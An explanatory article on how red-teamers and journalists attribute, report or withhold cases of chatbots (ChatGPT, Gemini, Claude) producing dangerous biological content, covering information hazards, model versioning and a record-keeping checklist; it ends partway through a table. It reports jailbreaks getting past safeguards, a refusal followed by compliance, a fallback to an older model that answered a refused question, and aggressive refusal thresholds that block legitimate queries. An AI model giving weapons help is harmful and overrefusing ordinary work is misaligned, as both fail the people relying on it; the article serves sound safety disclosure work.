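# Naming the AI model behind dangerous biological information: how scientists attribute, report and withhold

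## What a public warning can name and what it can withhold

Chatbots can produce text about pathogens and toxins that biologists consider dangerous, and since at least 2023 scientists have tested them to find out when they do. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately probe a system for harmful behaviour, often under contract to its developer. Some testers later warn the public about what they saw, but only some of these warnings name the AI system. Whether they name it affects how far others can check the finding and how much a malicious reader can learn from it.

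A New York Times report of April 2026, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, includes examples of both naming an AI model and withholding its name. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper about a chatbot that had laid out a plan for a biological attack. An AI company had hired him to test the chatbot before its release, and he would not name it because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and named all three.

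Someone issuing a public warning can disclose or withhold the AI system, the hazardous content of its answer, and the way the user got that answer, in any combination. Relman and Esvelt each disclosed some things and withheld others. Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen as well as the product. Esvelt withheld some of his chats because he thought they were too dangerous to share. Unlike Relman, a scientist in the Midwest named the product, Google's Deep Research, but withheld his own name for fear of professional reprisal.

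Developers also publish warnings about their own systems. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company did not say which countries the scientists worked in, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's coverage.

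| Warning | System | Hazardous content | How the user got the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relman, hired by a company | Does not name it | Gives the kind of plan, not the pathogen | Says only that he was testing before release |
| Esvelt, sharing his own chats | Names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Gives the topics; keeps some chats back | Describes his approach in general |
| Scientist in the Midwest | Names Google's Deep Research | Gives the kind of request, not the virus | Quotes a few words of the request |
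| The New York Times, own test | Names ChatGPT | Does not name the virus | Mentions a known technique without explaining it |
| Anthropic, on its own users | Names Claude | Gives the type of research | Mentions that some users got round blocks |

Research papers can also anonymise a result by replacing the model's name with a letter, a colour or a general description.

### What the name refers to

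A public warning that names "ChatGPT", "Gemini" or "Claude" can still leave room for dispute about which model was involved, because each name covers more than one model. Google, for example, told the newspaper that Esvelt's chats came from an earlier model of Gemini.

A student might open the Claude app in November 2026, select Claude Fable 5.2 and ask for help with coursework on how vaccines work. The app is the product. Fable is the model, the trained AI system that the app runs on. The number 5.2 is the version, one fixed release of the model. The student could also reach Fable by another access route, either a developer interface (API) or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Goel lists in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Every route has safeguards, including refusals trained into the model and separate filters that check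 what goes in and what comes out.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags the coursework as hazardous. Anthropic then serves a reply from Claude Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the student saves that reply under the heading "Fable 5.2", the label is wrong. The substitute has also changed over time. When the first Fable came out in June, blocked questions went to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Users saw a notice of the switch, and Fable 5 could also be set to refuse outright, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

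One model can also have two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Fable could therefore block a question that Mythos answers in full.

Safeguards can also change while a model's name stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked, while still barring work that can be used for harm as well as good, such as virology and toxicology. Two testers who put the same question to "Claude Fable 5" in July and in late August could therefore have got different results and both reported them correctly,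 so the date of a test matters nearly as much as the model's name.

Open-weight models are different because anyone can download their parameters, and the developer cannot recall or update downloaded copies. A warning about such a model may therefore stay true for as long as people keep those copies.

### Information hazards

Scientists who leave out a pathogen's name or the wording of a question are usually worried about an information hazard. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) to the risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, a confident but wrong set of laboratory instructions falls outside the definition, even if it looks alarming.

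Bostrom classified information hazards by what is communicated. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, because a capable reader can work them out. Pointing to a dangerous possibility that is already public creates an attention hazard. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and that pointing to the potent ones shortens the search.

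Under these categories, the three parts of a warning about a chatbot seem to carry unequal risks. The text of an answer may be a data hazard, and the bare description of a plan may be an idea hazard. The system's name contains no biology, so on its own it is at most an attention hazard, since a malicious reader could learn from it where to ask. That hazard looks small when the candidates are a few famous chatbots that the reader could try in turn. It grows if the warning also explains how the tester got past the safeguards. Silence is also risky. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary may infer from the concealment that the hidden thing is worth having.

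Biosecurity researchers took up the concept of information hazards because biological information, as distinct from physical samples, was a growing part of their problem. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that information is high-risk when it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. They added that the degree of hazard depends on who might use the information. A hostile state may be able to do harm with a fact that a lone terrorist could not use.

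One of their cases shows how withholding information can hinder other researchers. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. They published the finding without the genetic sequence. This made misuse harder, but it also sharply limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had also hidden a possible error. Leaving a chatbot unnamed creates the same difficulty, because outsiders cannot repeat the test.

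Lewis and colleagues recommended disclosing information in whatever way gives well-meaning people the largest advantage over malicious ones, rather than publishing everything. One such way is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it and later tells the public, on agreed terms.

### Four claims that a warning may make

Readers of a warning tend to infer more than the tester has shown. "A chatbot told a scientist how to make a weapon" can be read as any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the system answered, that the answer was accurate, that it added something a search would not have given, or that it would help someone cause harm.

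A system's refusal rate is the share of hazardous test questions that it declines to answer in substance. A low refusal rate, like a saved conversation, is evidence that the system responds, but not that its responses are accurate. To establish accuracy, someone with the right expertise has to check the text, or a laboratory has to test it.

To show that an AI model's answer added anything, researchers need to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with other resources, such as web search. In a February 2026 study, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues asked whether models let novices do better than they would with the internet alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

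Harm is the hardest claim to support because it depends heavily on factors outside the conversation, including the user's materials, equipment, skill and intent. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, told The New York Times that he doubted an amateur could build a virus from instructions, any more than a hobbyist could take apart and rebuild a Swiss watch. He was worried about experienced people using AI.

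One of these claims can be true even if another is not. The scientist in the Midwest thought that the answer he received was partly wrong but could still have given significant help to someone with bad intentions. An answer copied faithfully from a textbook would be accurate but add nothing. In a recent exercise, Claude Mythos 5.2 saved expert teams a great deal of time on plans that graders did not think would work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic's results: graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

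Separating the claims helps explain the companies' replies to Esvelt's transcripts. In the replies that the newspaper printed, none of the three companies denied that its system had produced the text. Google said the information was publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI said its example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do damage in the real world. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need in order to act. Esvelt had settled where the text came from by naming the systems, and the dispute was entirely about how much the text could help someone cause harm. Naming a model supports only the claim that somebody has tested, and a transcript alone supports only the weakest claim, that the model produced the text.

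Anthropic has since gone much further in describing its own models, which it sorts by two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. "CB-2" concerns novel weapons and the rare expertise they require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies a release, places the model they share at CB-1 and short of CB-2. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same result but words it more cautiously, stating that the company "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic also treats Opus 5 this way, the model that answers when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology question. It considers the help that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give to would-be weapon makers to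 be limited.

None of this proves Esvelt right about his transcripts. A model that can give meaningful help may still have given none in a particular conversation, and the public uses these models through safeguards meant to block that help. But at least one major developer no longer believes that its own best models can only repeat what is already on the internet, which rules out dismissing such warnings on the grounds that chatbots can never do more than that.

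### Who ran the test

The tester's relationship with the developer also affects how much weight a warning carries. Relman worked for the company whose product he tested, and its contract governed what he could say afterwards. Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, is less constrained. He also probes chatbots and shares the results with the press, including some that embarrass his former clients.

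Outside research groups choose their own questions, but their researchers can have close ties to AI companies. Zhang was working at the data company Scale AI when he published his uplift study with co-authors from Oxford, Berkeley and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. He has worked at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times.

Government institutes have public duties and no product to sell, but they often need a developer's cooperation to see a model early. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute and two other outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will support medical research and work to keep AI from helping weapon makers, has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab may do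 excellent work, but readers should know about this funding when it reports on either company's models.

Journalists can test a public chatbot without permission, but they usually lack the training to judge its answers, so The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. A newspaper also may not be neutral. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the report. People with the fewest ties to a developer also tend to have the least access to its products. Relman examined a product before its public release, while the reporters' own test covered only publicly available ones.

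## Conversations published by scientists and journalists

Many public warnings about chatbots and biological weapons rest on conversations that testers saved and later shared in part. The New York Times based its 29 April 2026 report on more than a dozen such conversations, which experts had shared with it over the previous months. The experts chose what to share, and the newspaper did not report how many similar attempts had ended in a refusal. The report is therefore good evidence of what chatbots have produced, but not of how often they produce it.

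### The scientists' claims and the developers' replies

David Relman spoke with the chatbot one evening in the summer of 2025. He told the newspaper that it explained how to make a notorious pathogen harder to treat, then described how to release the pathogen in public, and answered questions he had not thought to ask.

Relman did not name the pathogen, for fear of inspiring an attack, and readers had little need to know it. Leaving out the company's name mattered more, because no developer had to answer for the conversation. Relman also said that the company added some safeguards after his test but that he thought them insufficient. Nobody outside the company can check either statement. Because he tested the model before its release, the public may never have had access to the version that alarmed him.

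Kevin Esvelt named the systems he had used, so their developers could respond. He showed the newspaper a chat in which Gemini listed five diseases that could hit the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. In another, Gemini gave advice on getting a weapon past airport security. Based on a review by its own biology experts, Google replied that the chats came from an earlier model and contained only public, harmless information. The printed reply does not identify that model, so it is hard for others to repeat the test. If the ranking was what helped, it also matters little that each fact was public. Bostrom called this kind of pointer an attention hazard.

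Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a new toxin meant for rodents, and he said that a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford disagreed, distinguishing plausible text from usable help. She also said that Anthropic had set aggressive refusal thresholds for biology and accepted that Claude would turn away some legitimate questions. A toxicologist would have to judge whether the recipe would work, and the newspaper printed no outside expert's opinion of it.

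The ChatGPT conversation contains both a refusal and an answer. Esvelt asked about releasing substances from high altitude. ChatGPT warned him repeatedly and declined to model the spread of biological material, including pollen, saying the result would be too easy to misuse. But it then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city, so a tester who had stopped at the warning would have recorded a refusal.

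Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, took this example more seriously than OpenAI, which saw no meaningful help in it. He told the newspaper that chats about logistics, including this one, could help experienced biologists refine a plan, because their main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. OpenAI and Kuhn could both be right if the answer helps only a few people.

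Esvelt was looking for failures, as red-teamers do. He sometimes questioned the chatbots in an assumed role and often as a version of himself. He also told the newspaper that companies should block a wider range of biology for everyone except approved users. He and other scientists worried that press coverage could guide an attacker, but they hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to fix the problems the scientists found. None of this makes his transcripts less genuine, but they are a collection of failures and don't show how the chatbots would respond to an ordinary user's questions.

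The scientist in the Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, which compiles long reports from web searches, for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received about 8,000 words. Google's spokesperson said that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, including this one. That comes close to accepting that the system should have refused, though a company may also block a question out of caution. Google's reply was about its models, but the scientist had named a product, and the newspaper did not report which model the product was using. The statement that the protocol was flawed but still useful depends on the scientist's expertise, which readers cannot judge because he is anonymous.

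### The unnamed report about Gemini

Directly after Google's assurance, the newspaper cited "a new report" in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions. It did not say who wrote the report or which version of Gemini they tested. Readers learn the developer's name but not the source of the evidence, which is the reverse of Relman's case.

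*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that measures how 52 models respond to high-risk biological questions, is the closest match in subject to the document that the newspaper cited in April. It cannot be that document, because the paper dates from July 2026 and includes tests from 2 July. Some of those tests were repeats, so earlier results existed, and a reporter might have seen them, but that is a guess.

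The report remains unidentified, but a preprint of 6 April 2026, *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026), fits the date better. Richter judged that Gemini's safeguards had not kept pace with its abilities. But he compared the chatbots mainly on harmless or ambiguous questions and put his most hazardous ones only to Gemini, so his work could not support a ranking on high-risk questions.

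Even without it, the finding and Google's assurance do not contradict each other. Google said its newest models would now refuse particular questions, while the report apparently concerned a refusal rate across many questions. A developer can block every question a newspaper shows it, and its models may still rarely refuse the questions it hasn't been shown.

### The newspaper's own checks

The seven outside experts judged the conversations by reading them. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". His opinion is useful for judging plausibility, but neither he nor the others could tell from a transcript whether a plan would succeed.

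The reporters also questioned the chatbots directly. ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus after they used a standard form of jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a system's safeguards. OpenAI said that it regularly monitored for such weaknesses. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the safeguards of the leading models to a flimsy wooden fence. The test shows that the safeguards failed on that occasion, but not how much the failure mattered, because the newspaper did not describe the details.

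One test of Claude is relevant to whether a finding remains true after the developer responds to it. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that it would no longer discuss a certain threat to agriculture. When the reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused, as he had described, but offered to continue the conversation with a previous version, which then described in detail the conditions in which the microbe would destroy a crop.

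Sanderford said that the offer was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. There is some sense in this, since a weaker model usually knows less and a user with an innocent question still gets a reply. But the policy depends on the weaker model's answers being harmless, and in this case the older model answered the question that the newer one had refused. The newspaper did not report whether an expert had checked the answer for accuracy, which would have helped to settle whether Anthropic's assumption held. The test does show that one version of Claude could refuse a question that another version answered on the same day.

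### The 2023 White House demonstration

The virus that ChatGPT discussed with the reporters had featured in an earlier demonstration. In the spring of 2023, a biosecurity expert took a box of test tubes to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing of the White House, to show officials what a chatbot could help a terrorist obtain. The tubes held pieces of synthetic DNA that were not infectious in that form. Press accounts differ on which chatbot had helped.

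In 2026 The New York Times attributed the help to ChatGPT. It reported that Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen and received accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to the meeting.

Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), a podcast episode from sixteen months after the briefing, tells the story differently. The man with the box was Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Anthropic had hired him to test Claude, and his team spent more than 150 hours asking it questions a terrorist might ask. The reporter, Riley Griffin, had spoken to several people who attended the briefing. An Anthropic founder told her the company had since made changes to address the weaknesses Casagrande's team found.

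Griffin's written feature linked Claude to the contents of the box more directly. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemistry blog, quotes a long passage from it. According to that passage, Casagrande turned to Esvelt to buy the DNA needed for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested, and Claude had also given tips on buying it. In the same passage, Griffin reports that Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings.

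| Account | Who questioned the chatbot | System | Who prepared the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, August 2024 | Casagrande's team, working for Anthropic | Claude | Esvelt bought the DNA; Casagrande assembled the box |
| The New York Times, April 2026 | Esvelt | ChatGPT | Esvelt filled the tubes and packed the box; a colleague carried it |

Casagrande's public account does not resolve the difference. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, submitted to a United States Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023, Casagrande (2023) named Anthropic as the developer that had first approached his firm, but he described the results as those of "frontier" language models in general. He gave no model or version and did not mention the box. He called the statement a summary of what he could share publicly.

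Both newsrooms may be right. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Casagrande's team had evaluated Claude "and other large language models", so he was not working with Claude alone. Claude could have suggested the pathogen to his team, and Esvelt could separately have asked ChatGPT how to assemble it. Someone's memory may also have slipped in the three years before the 2026 article, or one of the newsrooms may have made a mistake. People sometimes say "ChatGPT" to mean chatbots in general, and even Bloomberg's feature could mislead a hurried reader about which model was used. Its opening paragraphs, free to read in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), mention "an AI chatbot" and then tools like ChatGPT, but not Claude.

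The evidence that Casagrande tested Claude is strong, since Semafor, Bloomberg and his own statement all support at least part of it. The evidence that Claude's answers determined what went into the box comes from Bloomberg, and the evidence that ChatGPT's did comes from The New York Times. Later repetitions add no evidence for either model. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* names ChatGPT only because it was summarising the newspaper. The MIT Media Lab's website carries an extract from the article, under the title *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, by Gabriel Dance, with the sentence about ChatGPT intact, which is a faint sign that nobody at Esvelt's own university objected to it. A dated transcript showing the version would settle which model was used.

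The demonstration itself also drew an objection, whichever chatbot was behind it. Chemjobber was unimpressed by the box and thought it had worked because the audience were not scientists. He argued that having synthetic DNA is a long way from having a weapon, and that a university library would probably help a would-be attacker more than a chatbot would. The first point is hard to dispute. The box showed that someone could buy the materials, which is a finding about the companies that sell DNA as much as about AI. Neither he nor the officials had the evidence needed to compare the chatbot with a library, because a demonstration with one box and no comparison group cannot show what the chatbot added.

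### Share links and a chatbot as witness

The White House accounts conflict partly because the public has no record of the conversations. In a preprint written at Binghamton University, Richter tries to supply such records without spreading dangerous text.

Richter provided share links for his harmless test questions. These links open a saved conversation on the developer's own website. They are better evidence than screenshots because they are harder to fake and show the whole exchange instead of a chosen passage. He also gave the model names shown to users, such as "Gemini 3 Pro Thinking" and "ChatGPT 5.2 Auto". These are more precise than "Gemini" or "ChatGPT", although a menu label does not always identify a fixed version.

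He then held four conversations with Gemini on hazardous subjects and recorded the access route for each. He counts four "access environments" in his abstract but lists only three formats in his table, because two of the conversations ran in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another ran on a mobile device, and the fourth in AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search page, which he used without logging in. Recording the route is good practice because safeguards can differ between routes. However, his results cannot show whether they did, since each conversation had a different subject and any difference in the answers could just as well have come from the questions.

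Share links to these four conversations would have exposed the hazardous text. Richter instead opened the conversations in a browser alongside Gemini's browser agent, which can read the page on the screen. The agent, which he called a "Model Verifier", answered "true" or "false" to his claims about the conversations, and he published a link to that exchange.

The method protects the details, but it verifies very little. At best, the agent's answers show that the text on the screen matched Richter's description. Nothing in the preprint indicates that the agent consulted Google's records, and an agent that only reads a page would presumably give the same answers if someone had edited the page. The agent is also not an independent check on the biology. If Gemini was wrong about a laboratory step the first time, a Gemini agent may well repeat the error when asked to confirm it.

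How Richter questioned the agent weakens the result further. Chatbots tend to agree with what a user tells them, and he was asking about his own claims. He also covered all four conversations in a single exchange, so an early "true" could have influenced the later answers. When the agent kept offering further details, he took this as a sign that Google's safeguards were weak across the whole platform. The offers alone don't show that, because someone would have to accept them and check what the agent then provided.

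A virologist could have read the four conversations in confidence and given an independent opinion of them, and the details would have been just as well protected. The New York Times made roughly this arrangement with its seven experts.

### RAND's conversations with models from 2024

Some researchers name their models precisely but still face the objection that a conversation proves too little. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reports conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). RAND, an American research organisation, published the paper on the last day of 2025, when the models were at least a year old, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

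The three names show why models need careful labels. The word "new" is needed because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. "ChatGPT-4o" combines the name of a product, ChatGPT, with that of a model, GPT-4o, which leaves some doubt about whether the app's safeguards played a part. Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest of the three to identify because it is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same version again.

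According to Brent and McKelvey, all three models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus in the laboratory from commercially available DNA. They chose the virus as a test case for others. From the models' answers, they concluded that existing models could guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

That conclusion depends on an argument about tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down. Many safety assessments treat it as a barrier, since a chatbot can only supply words. Brent and McKelvey think these assessments overrate its importance. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb, and to past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They used such cases to list what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can describe those elements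 in words.

The bomb-maker is a fair counterexample to the claim that such work always needs a trained specialist. But he is a single case, from chemistry, and he succeeded, so his example cannot show how many people tried something similar and failed. Gustavo Palacios expressed the opposite intuition when he compared a virus to a Swiss watch. Dialogues cannot settle the question, because nobody in them has to carry out the work. Brent and McKelvey themselves called for better benchmarks, built on their list.

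### Counting the answers

Chatbots may answer the same question differently each time, so one conversation cannot show how a system usually behaves. In 2023, Casagrande's team therefore asked each of its several dozen questions at least ten times. Casagrande reported that the models answered almost all of them accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. With the developers' help, the team also put more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times, to versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. Those versions did significantly worse. Casagrande's statement does not identify the systems, whereas the press accounts of the box identify one but do not report how often it answered.

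In *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), NBC News reporters described trying one jailbreak on several OpenAI models and obtaining hundreds of responses about chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. They named four models on which it worked: o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which were available in ChatGPT, and the open-weight models oss-20b and oss-120b.

They also tested GPT-5, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and it refused harmful questions in all 20 attempts. GPT-5-mini, which replaced GPT-5 once a user reached a usage limit, complied 49% of the time. A warning that named only ChatGPT would therefore have been accurate for GPT-5-mini but not for GPT-5.

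GPT-5's 20 refusals in a row in NBC's test do not rule out occasional failures. A model that answered one harmful question in ten would still refuse 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20). NBC's percentages also do not measure biological risk alone, because the reporters asked about other kinds of weapons and bank fraud too, and the article gives no separate figure for biology.

NBC News also compared developers by trying the same jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. All of them declined to answer its questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This is more of a comparison than The New York Times offered, but it covers only one jailbreak, which the reporters had found to work on OpenAI's models. Another jailbreak might have produced different results. Esvelt's conversations with Claude and Gemini also show that a system that passes one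 tester's questions can still fail with a different tester.

The reporters asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to check the accuracy of ten answers that oss-120b had given about biological weapons. She found that individual steps often looked correct but seemed to come from different sources, and would probably not work as a complete set of instructions. So the jailbreak's success rate overstates the danger if readers take every success as a usable plan. Her review also covered only ten answers from one model, which is too few to conclude much about the other models.

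NBC sent its findings to OpenAI, which had invited reports of weaknesses that August. OpenAI replied that requests for help with causing mass harm broke its rules and that it was constantly refining its models. NBC then published the models' names but withheld its prompt, because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of them. It is uncertain how much protection withholding the prompt gave. The *04-mini* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the prompt as publicly known. NBC wrote only that researchers and users had documented thousands of jailbreaks, and this one may not have been among them.

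Withholding the prompt also prevents outsiders from checking whether it still works. NBC could rerun it on its copies of the two open-weight models and should get much the same results as in October 2025. Rerunning it in ChatGPT would test a different system, because OpenAI can replace a model or change a filter at any time.

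## Tying an answer to a particular model version

A warning that names only ChatGPT is hard to check, even on the day it appears, because readers can't tell which model wrote the text or whether another user could get the same answer. The app selects which model answers, and software developers who use OpenAI's models through an API may get a different version with fewer filters.

### One product, several models

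A Canadian audit shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the filters. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four chatbots in May and June 2026. One AI model played a persistent user and another graded the replies. They looked for harms that a Canadian online safety bill covers, such as encouraging self-harm and aiding terrorism, and did not ask about biology. They tested OpenAI's models through both the developer interface and the ChatGPT app, with about 60 conversations on each. The conversations ended with the harmful material in full 62% of the time through the developer interface and 38% of the time in the app.

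The developer interface gave Steel and colleagues GPT-5.3-chat, while the app, which they used with a free account, ran the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 the other 7%. They therefore could not tell whether the app's safeguards, its models or both had lowered the figure. They had picked GPT-5.3-chat because its ability lay between those of the other two, but its tendency to refuse requests may not. They also reached it through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to many companies' models, and the broker's handling could have affected the results.

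In *Some AI chatbots are much better at blocking harmful content than others*, Osman (2026) distinguished OpenAI's developer model from its app but credited the app with better filtering, a conclusion the researchers had avoided. The article also printed Google's reply that the Gemini app has extensive safeguards. The article's only percentage for Gemini, 62%, came from the developer interface. Osman indicated that Gemini's app was no better at filtering, but did not give the audit's 67% figure for the app.

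ChatGPT sometimes began a conversation with GPT-5.5 and switched to a smaller model partway through. A single transcript can therefore contain answers from two models, and a tester who notes the model's name only at the start may attribute a dangerous answer to the wrong one.

A new version of a model can also behave differently in ways that an overall figure doesn't show. Google released a new Gemini Flash model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the developer-interface tests on it. The share of attacks that succeeded changed little, from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks about self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, while those about cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These are small numbers, but a tester who recorded only "Gemini Flash" could have reported either result for either subject.

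Developer interfaces do not always keep a model fixed either. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. When they tested the same developer interface two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. They used the model names "chatgpt-4o-latest" and "gpt-5-chat-latest", and OpenAI can switch a name ending in "latest" to a newer release. A dated name such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" is much better evidence of a fixed version, although the user still relies on the company to keep it fixed.

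Kirgis and colleagues also compared the app with the developer interface, using the model names that OpenAI provides for studying the app's behaviour. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the app is always safer, or apply a standard correction to results from the developer interface.

A larger comparison by Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, supports this. They put identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot apps. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API. The researchers tried to make the API behave like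 the app by changing its settings and adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions, but this did not reliably close the gap. They could not confirm that the API and the app used the same model, because companies do not generally disclose which version wrote a given reply. Their questions covered general knowledge, bias and flattery, so the size of the gap for hazardous biology is unknown.

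### The identifying record

Developers need more than a product's name to investigate a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts, including staff of the large developers. The developers wanted to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, which can determine what law applies. Most forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

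Longpre and colleagues then built their own form. Its fields include the time, a session identifier that helps a developer find the conversation in its logs, the steps for reproducing the flaw, statistical evidence and supporting files. It has no separate fields for account type or web search, both of which Wang and colleagues had to control to make a fair comparison. A tester who combines the two lists would keep the following record.

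| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The full name, with any date in it, for each reply | An app can switch models during a conversation |
| Access route | App, search page, developer interface or reseller | Models and filters differ between routes |
| Date and time | When each attempt began, with the time zone | A company can change a model or filter without renaming it |
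| Place | The country from which the tester connected | Laws and safeguards can vary by region |
| Settings | Reasoning level, randomness and similar choices | The same model can answer differently |
| System instructions | Any standing instructions that the tester gave | They shape every reply but may not appear in the chat |
| Account type | Free, paid or business; whether memory was on | Companies may give subscribers different models, and earlier chats can affect later ones |
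| Full conversation | Every message, including refusals and attached files | A late answer can depend on an early message |
| Number of attempts | All of them, including those that failed | Without it, nobody can estimate how often the system answers |
| Web search | On, off or impossible to turn off | The dangerous text may have come from a web page |

Normally, only the conversation, and perhaps the system instructions and attached files, would contain anything hazardous. A scientist could withhold those and publish the rest, which would make it harder for a developer to reply vaguely that the answer came from "an earlier model".

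The tester cannot fill in every row completely. Companies usually hide the instructions they add to their own apps, and a menu may not show which model is running. Testers also can't always control search. Wang and colleagues could not turn it off in Gemini's app, so they asked the model not to use it, which is a weaker safeguard. In such cases, a tester should write "unknown" instead of guessing.

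Longpre and colleagues understand the problem, but their example report still leaves gaps. It gives the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo". That covers three access routes and does not identify a dated release, although the description further down makes clear that the flaw involved the API. A completed checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a study unrelated to biosecurity, describes the route more precisely. It names the broker and the version of the software that sent the requests, and explains that each request carried no memory of earlier ones except where the experiment supplied it.

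### Proofs that a conversation is genuine

A complete record is still only the tester's word. Six kinds of evidence can support it, and they prove different things.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What the tester says appeared on the screen | Anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking a picture, or leave out earlier messages |
| Share link | That the developer's website holds the conversation | The user or company can delete it, and it may not show the model or standing instructions |
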